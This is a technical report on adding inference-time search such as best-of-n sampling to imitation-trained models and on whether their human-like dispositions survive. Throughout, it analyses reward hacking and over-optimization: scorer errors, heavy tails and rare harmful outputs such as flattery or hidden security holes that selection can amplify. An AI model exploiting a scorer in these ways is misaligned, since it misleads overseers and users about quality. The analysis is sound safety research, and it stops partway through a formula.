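# Inference-time search over imitation-learned models and its effect on their values

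## What it means to add search to a model that imitates people

Inference-time search means using extra computation, after a model has been trained, to choose among its possible outputs. This report is about search over imitative models, which are neural networks that learn to predict what people would write or do next and then produce text or actions of their own. Large language models start out this way, and so do some chess programs. Search makes such a model more capable without changing its weights (the numbers set during training). The combination particularly interests people who work on AI safety because an imitative model picks up human dispositions (stable tendencies such as telling the truth or avoiding harm) along with human skill, and it is not obvious that those dispositions remain once a search procedure picks the outputs.

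### What imitation training copies

During training, a language model receives the beginning of a document and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The training procedure then adjusts the model's weights to raise the probability of the token the human author wrote. To produce text, a program draws a token from the model's probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again. The probability of a whole output is the product of the probabilities of its successive tokens. The prior is the model's distribution over outputs before search is added.

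Models can also learn to play games by imitating people. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) trained 50-million-parameter networks on human chess games from an online database of roughly a billion games. The networks learned to play by predicting the next character in records of moves and results, written in ordinary chess notation. They were not given a board, the rules or the players' ratings.

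This procedure does not separate skill from habit. The loss (the quantity that training drives down) is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies with which people do things. If players of a certain level leave their queen to be taken in some position 30% of the time, their best possible imitator does too. It is likewise as polite and as honest as the people it imitates. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives two examples that show the range of what imitation requires. Continuing a worked solution to 347 × 28 takes multiplication, while continuing a story in which Linda asks David for a reference for a job he secretly wants takes some model of David's ambitions and of how he treats a friend.

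In the story, David writes a lukewarm reference, which shows that human-like behavior isn't always good. A freshly trained language model also doesn't have one fixed character, because much of its behavior depends on the prompt. Marks and colleagues recount that an early way to get a helpful assistant was to put fourteen sample conversations with one before the user's request, which made a helpful reply the most likely continuation. Such a model's "values" are therefore shorthand for what its outputs tend to be like, given a prompt.

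### Why imitation stops near the level of the people imitated

Zhang and colleagues turned the common intuition about a ceiling into a theorem. Suppose there are $k$ experts, and for each input a randomly chosen expert supplies the output. A learner with unlimited data that minimises the loss ends up with the plain average of the experts' output distributions. Expected reward (average quality, on whatever measure one likes) is linear in those distributions, so

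$$R(\text{imitator}) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R(\text{expert}_i) \le \max_i R(\text{expert}_i).$$

Three players who find the best move 50%, 60% and 70% of the time yield an imitator that finds it 60% of the time.

The theorem assumes that all the experts face the same inputs equally often, and that the program samples from the model exactly as trained. If either assumption fails, the model can exceed the ceiling. The best-studied way to do this is to lower the temperature, a setting that controls how strongly sampling favours the most likely outputs. At 1 the program samples from the prior unchanged, and near 0 it almost always gives the single most likely output. Sampling at low temperature amounts to a majority vote among the people imitated, which cancels mistakes that different people make in different places. The chess networks trained only on players rated up to 1000, or up to 1300,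 reached a rating of about 1500 at a temperature of 0.001. A third network, trained on players rated up to 1500, did not outplay its sources, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to less diversity in the data.

In a follow-up study, *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the small language model GPT-2 on paragraphs by simulated experts writing about a fictional world. Each expert had only a fifth of the facts right, and the experts' errors were independent. With 100 such experts, the model answered over 80% of questions correctly at temperature 0, but at temperature 1 its accuracy was close to theirs. Abreu and colleagues also found that a model can beat all its sources when people write mostly about what they know. This is presumably a large part of why one chatbot can discuss both cryptography and international law competently. Still, choosing the most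 common answer doesn't correct misconceptions that most people share and write about freely.

Imitation does limit a model's ability, but the limit is not strict, and it lies somewhere around the pooled competence of the people the model imitates. The chess networks surpassed the players they learned from by playing almost deterministically, which those players did not do. Lowering the sampling temperature is therefore already a small step away from imitation.

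A more ambitious way to get past the limits of imitation is to ask a predictive model what a more capable person who does not yet exist would write. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) proposes this, arguing that there is no reason to expect pure imitation to surpass the people imitated. It acknowledges that the outputs would still be limited to what some conceivable human could produce.

### Safe but too weak?

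Imitators may be safe even if they are limited. *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) argues that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few would accept human extinction if they did. A program that took control and then let everyone die would therefore be "an extremely poor imitation of any human", and training strongly favours good imitation. The paper also rebuts six opposing arguments, most of which describe a subroutine inside the imitator taking over its behaviour.

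One weakness is that no human has ever had the opportunity to take total control either, so there are no examples of what people do with it. But the objection that matters more for search concerns how capable imitators can be. In a forum exchange over a plan to rely on pure imitators, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes granted that imitation can capture a snapshot of a person but denied that it can capture how a person figures things out over weeks and months. The discussion under Byrnes's *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* (2026) includes a thought experiment on this point, in which a language model is trained on text with every trace of linear algebra removed. The model is then given linear algebra textbooks in its prompt and asked to solve problems that go beyond them. Byrnes predicts that it would fail because its weights are fixed, so it comes to each new token with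 the same ignorance of the subject, whereas a human student's brain would keep changing as she studied. Others replied that a model can write explanations for itself and build on them in later steps, so enough notes might substitute for changing the weights. Byrnes noted that nobody had run the experiment, and the thread did not settle the question.

Whichever side of the exchange is right, someone who adds a second mechanism to an imitator because it is too weak can no longer cite the safety of pure imitation as a reason to trust the result. Byrnes's example was a Pac-Man player trained to imitate people who were all very nice to the ghosts. If it then keeps improving by reinforcement learning (adjusting the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely), with the game's points as the score, it will soon stop being nice to the ghosts. Search is also a second mechanism, though a gentler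 one because it leaves the weights unchanged.

### The parts of a search

Every method in the following sections combines the same parts, which *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) describes formally.

- The **prior** proposes. It is the imitative model's distribution over outputs for a given prompt. Nothing that the prior fails to propose can win.
- The **scorer** ranks. It may be a neural network trained on human ratings, a set of software tests, or an estimate of who is winning a game. A formal proof checker is an exact checker, meaning that it is right by construction about the property it tests (whether the proof is valid, say, though not whether anyone wanted that theorem). Most scorers only approximate what their designers care about.
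- The **selection rule** turns scores into a choice. It can return the top-scoring of $n$ complete outputs (best-of-n sampling), pick at random from the top fraction (a quantilizer), adjust token probabilities while the text is still under way, or look several moves ahead before choosing one.

Huang and colleagues measure a scorer's error as its average squared distance from true quality over outputs drawn from the prior. Outputs that the prior rarely produces barely count in this average, so a scorer can have a low error and still be badly wrong about them.

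### Measuring how far behaviour has moved

The usual yardstick for the distance between the behaviour with search and the prior is the KL divergence (for Kullback and Leibler). For each output, take the logarithm of how many times likelier search has made it, then average over the outputs that the search actually returns:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{new} \,\|\, \text{prior}) = \sum_y \text{new}(y)\,\ln\frac{\text{new}(y)}{\text{prior}(y)}.$$

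With natural logarithms, divergence is measured in nats. Suppose that people who show a model their poems get a frank reply 90% of the time and a flattering one 10% of the time. If someone adds a search whose scorer favors flattery and the split becomes 50–50, the divergence is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1), which is about −0.29 + 0.80, or 0.51 nats. If the search always returns flattery, the divergence is ln 10, or about 2.3 nats. If it always returned a frank reply, the divergence would be only 0.11 nats, because most replies were already frank. Always returning something that the prior produces once in a thousand tries gives a divergence of 6.9 nats.

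KL divergence doesn't measure whether the change was for the better. If the example used correct proofs instead of flattering replies, every figure would be the same. A small KL divergence limits how much more common a rare kind of output can have become, which is why people use it as a safety margin, but a large one may just reflect a large gain in competence.

### Three things "intact" can mean

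Asking whether a model's values are intact under search runs together three questions, and they have different answers.

Adding search leaves the model's weights unchanged, so switching the search off restores the old behaviour exactly. This is not guaranteed with reinforcement learning, which changes the weights.

Adding search changes the distribution of the model's outputs, as it must to have any effect. How much the distribution changes, and in what direction, depends on the scorer and on how strongly the selection rule favors high-scoring outputs.

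Adding search can change whose aims a system serves, even if the network itself stays the same. Suppose the earlier Pac-Man player is frozen after learning from people who were nice to the ghosts, and a search then tries out its possible moves and plays whichever leads to the most points. The network still gives high probability to sparing the ghosts, but if eating them is worth points and the network gives those moves any appreciable probability, the system will eat them. Under light selection, the choice mostly reflects what the imitator tends to do, but as selection gets heavier, the imitator does little more than supply the options, and the scorer determines which one is picked. So it seems like a mistake to offer the frozen weights as evidence that the system's values are fine.

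### Two opposed answers

The case for optimism is that every candidate comes from a model of human behaviour, and a scorer that only ranks candidates cannot write new ones. If the model would produce a catastrophic output once in a billion samples, that output will almost never appear among a hundred candidates, however much the scorer favours it. There is some formal support for the premise that good imitators keep rare events rare. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2022), which Cohen and Hutter worked on, proves that if an event would have been unlikely with the human demonstrator in charge, its probability has an upper bound when the imitator is in charge. The theorem assumes that the imitator can ask the demonstrator for help and that no scorer selects among its outputs.

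The pessimistic answer focuses on which outputs search selects. Search is useful because it finds outputs better than the usual ones, so it favors unusual outputs, and these may well be the ones in which the model is least like a person. The scorer is also least reliable on these outputs. Best-of-n sampling can return answers that score high but are actually poor, which Huang and colleagues attribute to scorer errors in this tail of the distribution. On this view, it doesn't matter that the candidates are human-like on average, because search does not return the average candidate.

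Both answers can be right about different systems. Which one is right for a given system depends largely on how rare harmful outputs are under the prior, how many candidates the search considers, and whether the scorer rates the harmful ones highly. Researchers could in principle measure all three.

### Which models count as evidence

Most language models that people used in 2026 were not pure imitators. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) describes all cutting-edge language models as reinforcement learning agents that a KL penalty keeps close to a purely predictive model. It is an open question how much of the imitator remains after such training. Marks and colleagues think the later training mostly refines a character the model had already learned to simulate. Anthropic's *Persona selection model*, a shorter account of the same work, expresses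 less confidence that this will remain true as the later training gets longer and more intensive.

This makes experiments harder to interpret. If a heavily trained chatbot misbehaves under search, the cause may be the search or tendencies that reinforcement learning had already put into the prior, and good behaviour is just as ambiguous. The clearest evidence comes from language models that have had only predictive training, and from networks that copy human chess or Go moves. The literature often doesn't distinguish such models from those also trained with reinforcement learning. The formal framework of Huang and colleagues uses the same symbol for a model trained only on next-token prediction and for one that has since been through reinforcement learning. When a commenter asked which kind Byrnes's argument about continual learning was meant to cover, Byrnes admitted to having been a bit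 sloppy about it.

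## Best-of-n sampling and how far it can move a model

Best-of-n sampling is the simplest way to add search to a frozen model. A program sends the model the same prompt n times and collects n complete outputs, each an independent draw from the prior. It then runs the scorer on every output and returns the one with the highest score. With n = 1 this is ordinary sampling. Only the order of the scores matters, so doubling them all would not change which output is returned.

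Best-of-n sampling changes only how often each of the model's outputs is returned, and it is simple enough that the change can be calculated exactly.

### What selection does to the prior

*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) uses a toy model with three possible outputs. A single draw produces the lowest-scoring output 75% of the time, the middle one 20% and the top one 5%. With four draws, best-of-n returns the lowest output only if all four draws produce it, which happens 0.75⁴ = 31.6% of the time. It returns the top output if at least one draw produces it, which happens 1 − 0.95⁴ = 18.5% of the time, 3.7 times as often as with a single draw. It returns the middle output in the remaining cases, about 49.8% of the time.

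Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give the general rule for scores without ties. Let $F(y)$ be the chance that a single draw from the prior scores no higher than output $y$, and $F^-(y)$ the chance that it scores strictly lower. Then

$$\text{best-of-}n(y) = F(y)^n - F^-(y)^n.$$

Any particular page of text has a minute probability, so for long outputs the two chances are almost equal. The rule then reduces to a form that Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, work with:

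$$\text{best-of-}n(y) = n\,Q(y)^{n-1} \times \text{prior}(y),$$

where $Q(y)$ is the fraction of the prior's outputs that score below $y$. Since $Q$ is at most 1, the factor in front of the prior is at most $n$. Best-of-n therefore makes no output more than n times as likely as it was.

A shorter argument gives the same bound and also covers ties and whole categories of output. Best-of-n can only return one of its n draws. If the prior produces a certain kind of output with probability p, the chance that at least one of n draws is of that kind is at most np. This bound holds for any scorer, including one built to do harm.

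Few outputs get close to the full factor. An output becomes more likely only if $nQ^{n-1}$ exceeds 1, which at n = 1,000 means scoring in the top 0.7% of what the prior produces. Lower-scoring outputs become rarer. The factor depends only on an output's score, so two outputs with equal scores keep the relative odds they had under the prior. If a trait is unrelated to the score (British or American spelling, say), best-of-n doesn't change its frequency for any n. This is the strongest formal support for the idea that search can leave a model's dispositions unchanged, but it applies only to dispositions unrelated to the score.

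The n-fold bound also applies to the scorer's mistakes. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) measures how often a scorer puts two typical outputs in the wrong order, and shows that the error on the outputs best-of-n returns is at most n times as large. A scorer that gets 1% of pairs wrong could be wrong up to 12% of the time at n = 12, and at n = 100 the bound reaches 100% and no longer limits the error. The bound therefore allows true quality to fall as n rises.

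### The KL divergence

For best-of-n, the KL divergence is the average logarithm of the factor above, which is $\ln n + (n-1)\ln Q$. The winner's $Q$ behaves like the largest of n random numbers between 0 and 1, and the logarithm of that largest number averages $-1/n$. So the divergence comes to

$$\ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

Beirami and colleagues proved that this formula, which many papers had treated as exact, is only an upper bound. The true divergence can be far lower when the model has few likely outputs. If a model produces one of two outputs with equal probability, the divergence can never exceed ln 2, or 0.69 nats, but the formula grows without limit as n increases. In the three-output example with four draws, the true divergence is 0.42 nats and the formula gives 0.64. For open-ended text, the formula is nearly exact as long as n is small enough that samples rarely repeat. For a prompt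 such as "What is the capital of France?", it is much too high at about 20 draws.

| Draws (n) | No output becomes more than | KL divergence at most | Outputs that become more likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 times as likely | 0.64 nats | top 37% by score |
| 12 | 12 times | 1.57 nats | top 20% |
| 100 | 100 times | 3.62 nats | top 4.5% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 times | 5.91 nats | top 0.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 times | 12.82 nats | top 0.0014% |

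The n-fold bound in the table limits rare outputs much more tightly than the KL bound does. A system within 5.91 nats of the prior could return a particular output nearly half the time, even if that output has a one-in-a-million chance under the prior, and otherwise behave just as the prior does. Best-of-n with 1,000 draws has the same KL limit, but it can return that output at most once in 1,000 times. The n-fold bound is therefore more useful to someone worried about rare disasters, and a modest KL figure for a retrained model doesn't provide the same assurance.

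### Why more draws make a model more capable

Suppose a model solves some problem with probability p on each try. All n tries fail with probability $(1-p)^n$, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

If p, the chance that a single draw is correct, is 1%, then 100 draws contain a correct answer about 63% of the time, and 500 draws about 99% of the time. With 500 draws, a scorer that reliably recognises correct answers therefore raises the success rate from 1% to about 99% without changing the model's weights.

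The formula holds for one problem at a time, and applying it to an average success rate gives badly wrong forecasts. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) describes a model that solves maths problems 27% of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten tries would succeed on 96% of them. The real figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) shows that the failure rate on any single problem shrinks exponentially with the number of tries. Across a whole problem set, improvement is much slower and follows a power law, because a small group of problems with tiny success rates accounts for most of the remaining failures.

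In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) drew up to 10,000 outputs per problem from a range of models and measured how coverage, the fraction of problems that at least one output solves, grew with the number of outputs. The scores are now dated, but the results are useful here because some of the models were pure imitators. Pythia-160M, a very small language model with only predictive training, solved 0.27% of a set of maths problems with one try, and its coverage at 10,000 tries was 57%. Some of that is probably luck, since only the final answer counted and a model can guess a short number. Brown and colleagues read 105 worked solutions that had reached the right answer and found over 90% of them sound, but those came from a larger model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on easier problems.

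On competitive programming problems, all eight Pythia models scored zero, even with 10,000 tries. Brown and colleagues suspect that the models were trained on too little code. Selection multiplies an answer's probability, so it doesn't help when that probability is practically zero.

The best-known result came from DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, which its developers had also trained by reinforcement learning. It fixed 15.9% of a set of real software issues with one try and 56% with 250 tries. The record for any system making a single attempt was 43% at the time. Each project's own tests served as the scorer.

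Where no such tests exist, coverage is a poor guide to performance, because a system has to submit a single answer. On maths problems, Brown and colleagues found that going from 100 to 10,000 draws raised the coverage of Llama-3-8B-Instruct (also trained with reinforcement learning) from 82.9% to 98.4%. Over the same range, the best result from majority voting or a learned reward model rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%. Voting could not improve much, since a correct answer that turns up once in 1,000 draws never wins a vote. The reward model also failed to pick out such rare answers, though in principle it could have.

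Later studies have found the same gap. In *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026), going from 8 to 16 draws raised coverage on hard problems from 60% to 69%, but the accuracy of the selected answers stayed at 38%. Iyengar writes success as the probability that a correct candidate exists times the probability that the system selects it, and derives an upper limit on accuracy for scorers that only accept or reject. Suppose a tenth of a model's answers are right, and a checker accepts all of those along with 5% of the wrong ones. Then 69% of accepted answers are right, so a system that returns a random accepted answer can't exceed 69% accuracy, however many answers it draws.

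*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) found such ceilings in practice by running more thorough tests on programs that had passed a benchmark's standard tests. Weaker models had a larger share of passing programs that were wrong, so for some models even unlimited retries could not match a single try by a stronger one. Exact checkers, such as formal proof checkers, avoid this ceiling, but *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) points out that most tasks have no such checker.

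An imitative model can already produce rare correct answers before any further training, and reinforcement learning can remove them. Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, studied models that practise on problems with automatic checkers. This training often improves the first try, but with 256 tries the trained model may solve fewer distinct problems than the frozen model it started from. Zhou attributes this to the fact that training samples only a few attempts per problem. If the model solves a problem 1% of the time, a group of eight attempts contains no success 92% of the time. The rare solution then gets no reinforcement, and it can disappear as updates from easier problems make the model more uniform. Best-of-n sampling leaves the model unchanged, so it preserves the rare correct answers, but it also preserves the rare harmful outputs.

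### A one-in-a-million harm

If the prior produces a seriously harmful output once in a million draws, and the scorer ranks that output above everything else, best-of-n returns it whenever it appears among the draws. With n = 1,000, that happens with probability $1-(1-0.000001)^{1000}$, or about once in 1,000 prompts. A service that answers a million such prompts a day would go from roughly one harmful answer a day to roughly 1,000.

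This is the worst case the bound allows, and it depends on an extreme score. The table applies the factor $nQ^{n-1}$ to the same output, still with 1,000 draws, when the scorer ranks it lower.

| Share of the prior's outputs that score below it | Change in probability | How often best-of-n returns it |
|---|---|---|
| all | 1,000 times as likely | 1 in 1,000 |
| 99.9% | 368 times as likely | 1 in 2,700 |
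| 99% | 23 times less likely | 1 in 23 million |
| 50% | practically zero | never, in practice |

Under heavy selection, outputs that the scorer rates as merely good become rarer. Heavy selection is therefore dangerous only when the scorer rates harmful outputs as outstanding.

If harmful outputs have the same distribution of scores as harmless ones, their overall rate stays at one in a million for any n, because some become more likely and others less likely, and the changes cancel. But scorers that produce this result are probably rarer than they sound. Software tests that don't check for a hidden security hole can still make it more common. Suppose that 1% of a model's programs pass the tests, and that one program in a million passes and also contains the hole. A system that draws 1,000 programs and returns a random one that passes will deliver the hole about once in 10,000 times. This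 makes the hole 100 times as common, because the programs containing it pass the tests and most programs don't. Drawing more programs would not raise the rate further, since those with the hole are no more likely to be chosen than the others that pass.

If the scorer detects a harm and ranks it last, best-of-n returns a harmful output only when every draw is harmful. A harm that makes up 10% of the prior's outputs would get through four draws once in 10,000 times. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) proves a similar result and calls best-of-n "a safer policy" than the prior, because its average reward over the worst outcomes is never lower than the prior's, whatever fraction one counts as worst. The proof measures outcomes by the scorer's own reward, so it doesn't cover harms that the scorer fails to detect.

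The choice of n therefore depends on how rare good answers are compared with harmful ones. A system needs on the order of 1/p draws to find an answer that has probability p. If good answers appear once in 1,000 draws and a top-ranked harmful answer appears once in a million, 1,000 draws will include a good answer 63% of the time and the harmful one 0.1% of the time. On a task so hard that good answers are also one in a million, a system that draws enough to find them will find the harmful answer just as often. The n-fold bound therefore gives the least protection on the hardest problems, where people have the most reason to use search.

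### How best-of-n compares with reward training

The main alternative to search is to retrain the model on the scorer's ratings. Reinforcement learning from human feedback usually aims for a high average score minus a penalty, which is a constant β times the KL divergence from the original model. The distribution that does best on this objective is an exponentially tilted version of the prior:

$$\text{tilted}(y) \propto \text{prior}(y)\,e^{\,r(y)/\beta},$$

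where $r(y)$ is the score. Each extra β points of score multiply an output's relative odds by e, or about 2.7, so a small β means a strong push towards high scores. For a language model this distribution is out of reach as an exact target. As Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, explain, choosing even the next token from it would mean summing over every possible continuation of the text. Training only approximates it.

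Best-of-n also reweights the prior by score, with $nQ^{n-1}$ in place of the exponential. Gui and colleagues asked which reweighting gives the highest win rate for a given KL divergence, where the win rate is the chance that an output scores at least as high as a fresh draw from the prior. For best-of-n the win rate is n/(n+1), because each of n + 1 draws is equally likely to be the best and n of them belong to best-of-n. The optimal rule is an exponential tilt by rank, proportional to $e^{cQ}$ for some constant c. At the same divergence, best-of-n's win rate is within one percentage point of the optimal rule's for every n, and the gap is largest at n = 2. With four draws, best-of-n wins 80% of the time and the optimal rule wins about 80.4%.

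The two distributions are so close because, near the top of the ranking, $Q^{n-1}$ is almost the same as $e^{-(n-1)(1-Q)}$, which is exponential in rank. Best-of-n is thus essentially equivalent to ideal reward training with a KL penalty when the reward is rank. *Sample, Don't Search* (2025) shows that, under strong assumptions, best-of-n also approximates the tilt by raw score, with a strength that grows only about as fast as the square root of ln n.

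The optimality result concerns win rate, which counts a narrow win as much as a large one. If the size of the score matters, best-of-n can do much worse. In the three-output example from *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment*, the outputs score 0.016, 0.164 and 0.820. With four draws, best-of-n puts half of the probability on the middle output, which ranks well but has a low score, so the divergence increases for only a small gain in score. The paper finds that best-of-n stays well short of the best trade-off between score and divergence until n reaches about 50. Some remedies need little extra computation. For example, Khalaf and colleagues draw the number of samples at random from a Poisson distribution, and show that when scores are evenly spread the result is within 0.007 nats of the tilted distribution.

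For a model's dispositions, it matters more whether KL divergence captures the changes that people would notice. Gui and colleagues doubt that it does. They fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B to imitate replies that people preferred, then compared best-of-8 sampling with common methods of preference training. At similar win rates, some of the trained models wrote replies nearly twice as long as before, and the estimated KL divergence did not reflect this. Best-of-8 changed the length very little. This fits the earlier point that selection doesn't change what the scorer doesn't reward, although length is only one trait and eight draws are few. If the scorer had favoured long answers, best-of-n would have lengthened them too.

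### What the bound covers

Beirami and colleagues suggest that their results could help risk-management teams by guaranteeing that a deployed system does not drift too far from "a safe reference policy". The guarantee assumes that the reference policy is safe. The n-fold bound limits how much selection can amplify that policy's behavior, which is of little use if the policy already behaves badly too often. If a model flatters people in 10% of its replies and the scorer rates flattery highest, choosing the best of ten draws makes 65% of the replies flattering. Once n reaches 1/p, the bound no longer limits how often an output of probability p can appear.

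The probability p also depends on the prompt. A threat is much more likely as the next line of a crime novel than in a recipe, and best-of-n multiplies the probability for the given prompt.

The bound also assumes a fixed number of draws and a single choice between complete outputs. A program that keeps sampling until an output passes a test has no fixed n. It can make an output more likely by a factor of one over the pass rate, which is 10,000 if one draw in 10,000 passes. When a system selects at every step of a long task, these factors can multiply. Sriraman and Block analyse a version that keeps the factor at about M, however many draws there are, by returning a random pick from the top 1/M of the draws (a form of quantilizer).

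Even then, someone has to find out how often the prior produces the harmful output, which is hard to do by testing the model without search. A tester who reads 10,000 ordinary outputs has only a 1% chance of seeing a harm that occurs once in a million outputs, whereas a system that uses 1,000 draws per answer makes 10,000 draws in its first ten answers.

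## What happens when the scorer is wrong

Under best-of-n sampling, a candidate can win because it is good or because the scorer overrates it. The more candidates a system draws, the more likely they are to include a badly overrated one. The n-fold bound limits how common such outputs can become, but whether they win depends on what kind of mistakes the scorer makes.

### The winner's curse

In best-of-n sampling, the winning candidate's score is usually too high, even if the scorer's errors average zero across all candidates. Khalaf and colleagues call this the winner's curse, a term economists use for auctions. When several companies bid for an oil field of uncertain value, the highest bid tends to come from the company that overestimated the value most, so the winner overpays.

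The simplest model treats each score as true quality plus a random error. If both follow normal distributions (bell curves) and are independent, the expected quality of an output with score $s$ is

$$\text{average quality} + (s - \text{average score}) \times \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{error})}.$$

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses this formula to describe a mild form of the problem. If the errors vary as much as quality does, half of the winner's apparent advantage is real. Measured in standard deviations of true quality, the best of 100 draws scores about 3.5 above average but is only about 1.8 better than average. With 10,000 draws, the figures are 5.4 and 2.7, so both the shortfall and true quality have grown. In this model, the winner's curse makes the real gain from search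 smaller than the scored gain, but it never makes the output worse.

A scorer can in principle avoid the curse by discounting high scores that rest on little evidence. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) analyses an ideal scorer that rates each output at its expected quality given all the available comparison data. In their model, the outputs it selects are on average exactly as good as their scores, however strong the selection. Real scorers are neural networks that only approximate this ideal, and they are often confident about outputs unlike any they were trained on.

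### One overrated output in a thousand

Over-optimization, where true quality falls while the score still rises, requires worse errors than these. Suppose the quality of a model's outputs is spread evenly from 0 to 100, and the scorer rates 999 outputs in 1,000 exactly right. The remaining one is worthless, with a quality of 0, but the scorer gives it 100. Best-of-n returns an overrated output whenever there is at least one among the draws. Otherwise it returns the best of n correctly scored outputs, whose quality averages 100n/(n+1). The average true quality is therefore

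$$0.999^n \times \frac{100\,n}{n+1}.$$

| Draws (n) | Chance that the winner is an overrated output | Average score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 50 | 50 |
| 10 | 1% | 91 | 90 |
| 31 | 3% | 97 | 94 |
| 100 | 10% | 99 | 90 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 100 | 37 |
| 10,000 | 99.995% | 100 | 0 |

True quality peaks at 31 draws. By about 690 draws it has fallen back to 50, the level of the model without any search, and at 10,000 draws the system almost always returns something worthless. The scores keep rising throughout, so the decline can't be detected from them. Testing the scorer beforehand might not reveal the problem either, because someone who checked its ratings of 300 ordinary outputs would have a 74% chance of finding no mistakes.

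The best number of draws also depends on how bad the overrated outputs are. If they are harmful and count as −10,000 on the same scale, the best number drops from 31 to 2.

### Heavy and light tails

In that example, the scorer's mistakes all fall on worthless outputs. If errors are instead unrelated to quality, the outcome depends on how quickly large errors become rare. A distribution has a light tail if the probability of extreme values falls at least exponentially fast, as with people's heights, and a heavy tail if it falls more slowly, as with wealth.

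The normal errors in the first model have light tails, and quality kept rising with n. Now suppose quality is still normal, but the chance of an error larger than $t$ is $1/t^2$. Among 10,000 draws, the largest error is typically around 100, while the best output is only about 3.9 standard deviations above average. The output with the largest error therefore scores highest almost regardless of its quality, and on average it is hardly better than a random draw.

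*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a similar contrast for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. (Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.) When errors are light-tailed, the best policies reach arbitrarily high true quality as the penalty weakens, but when errors are heavy-tailed, some policies get arbitrarily high scores while being no better than the original model.

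The penalty fails because such a policy can stay very close to the original model. With the $1/t^2$ errors, an error of at least a million has a one-in-a-trillion probability. Suppose a retrained model produces outputs with errors of that size 0.1% of the time and otherwise behaves as before. Its average score rises by at least 1,000, but its KL divergence from the original model is only 0.02 nats. If the tail were exponential, the one-in-a-trillion threshold would be an error of about 28, and the same change would add only about 0.03 to the average score. The n-fold bound rules out this kind of jump for best-of-n.

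Kwa and colleagues also searched for extreme scores in existing reward models and found them consistent with light-tailed error. They warn that later sources of reward may have heavy-tailed error, because heavy tails are common in the real world. Light tails alone do not protect quality, either. In the example with one overrated output in a thousand, no error exceeds 100 points, yet quality collapses because the errors fall on the worst outputs.

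### What the experiments measured

Gao and colleagues were the first to measure the rise and fall of true quality carefully. Human ratings were too expensive for this, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, as a stand-in for people and defined its score as the truth. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's comparisons of pairs of outputs. They then selected outputs by proxy score and checked their gold scores to see how much of the apparent improvement was real. The outputs came from GPT-3 models fine-tuned only on human demonstrations, so the best-of-n results are about imitative models.

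With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues found that the gain in gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(\alpha' - \beta' \ln d),$$

where the constants depend on the proxy. They chose the best-of-n formula using data from up to 1,000 draws, and it went on to predict the results for up to 60,000.

The best-of-n curve is a parabola. It peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. The decline is slow because the divergence grows only with ln n. If quality peaked at 100 draws, it would return to its starting level at about 5 million. This decline is far gentler than the collapse in the table, presumably because badly overrated outputs were rarer, or less bad, than in the example.

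Reinforcement learning takes much more KL divergence than best-of-n to produce the same gain or the same decline. Each training step changes an already changed model, and the divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. A KL divergence that indicates heavy over-optimization under best-of-n may therefore be harmless under reinforcement learning. The two methods looked more alike when measured against the proxy score, though reinforcement learning peaked at a higher gold score. Adding a KL penalty affected the gold score about as much as stopping training earlier, though Gao and colleagues thought this might depend on their settings.

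They attribute the decline mainly to outputs unlike those in the proxy's training data. For instance, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may keep giving longer answers higher scores well past the point where length helps. The gold score declined less with larger proxies. Increasing the imitative model from 1.2 billion to 6 billion parameters made little difference. The gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was about the same. With only two sizes compared, this is weak evidence that a better imitator neither protects against a bad scorer nor makes the problem worse.

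The proxies also improved with more training data, but Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how much. Aouad and colleagues supply one. In their model the gain in true quality from any selection method is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}},$$

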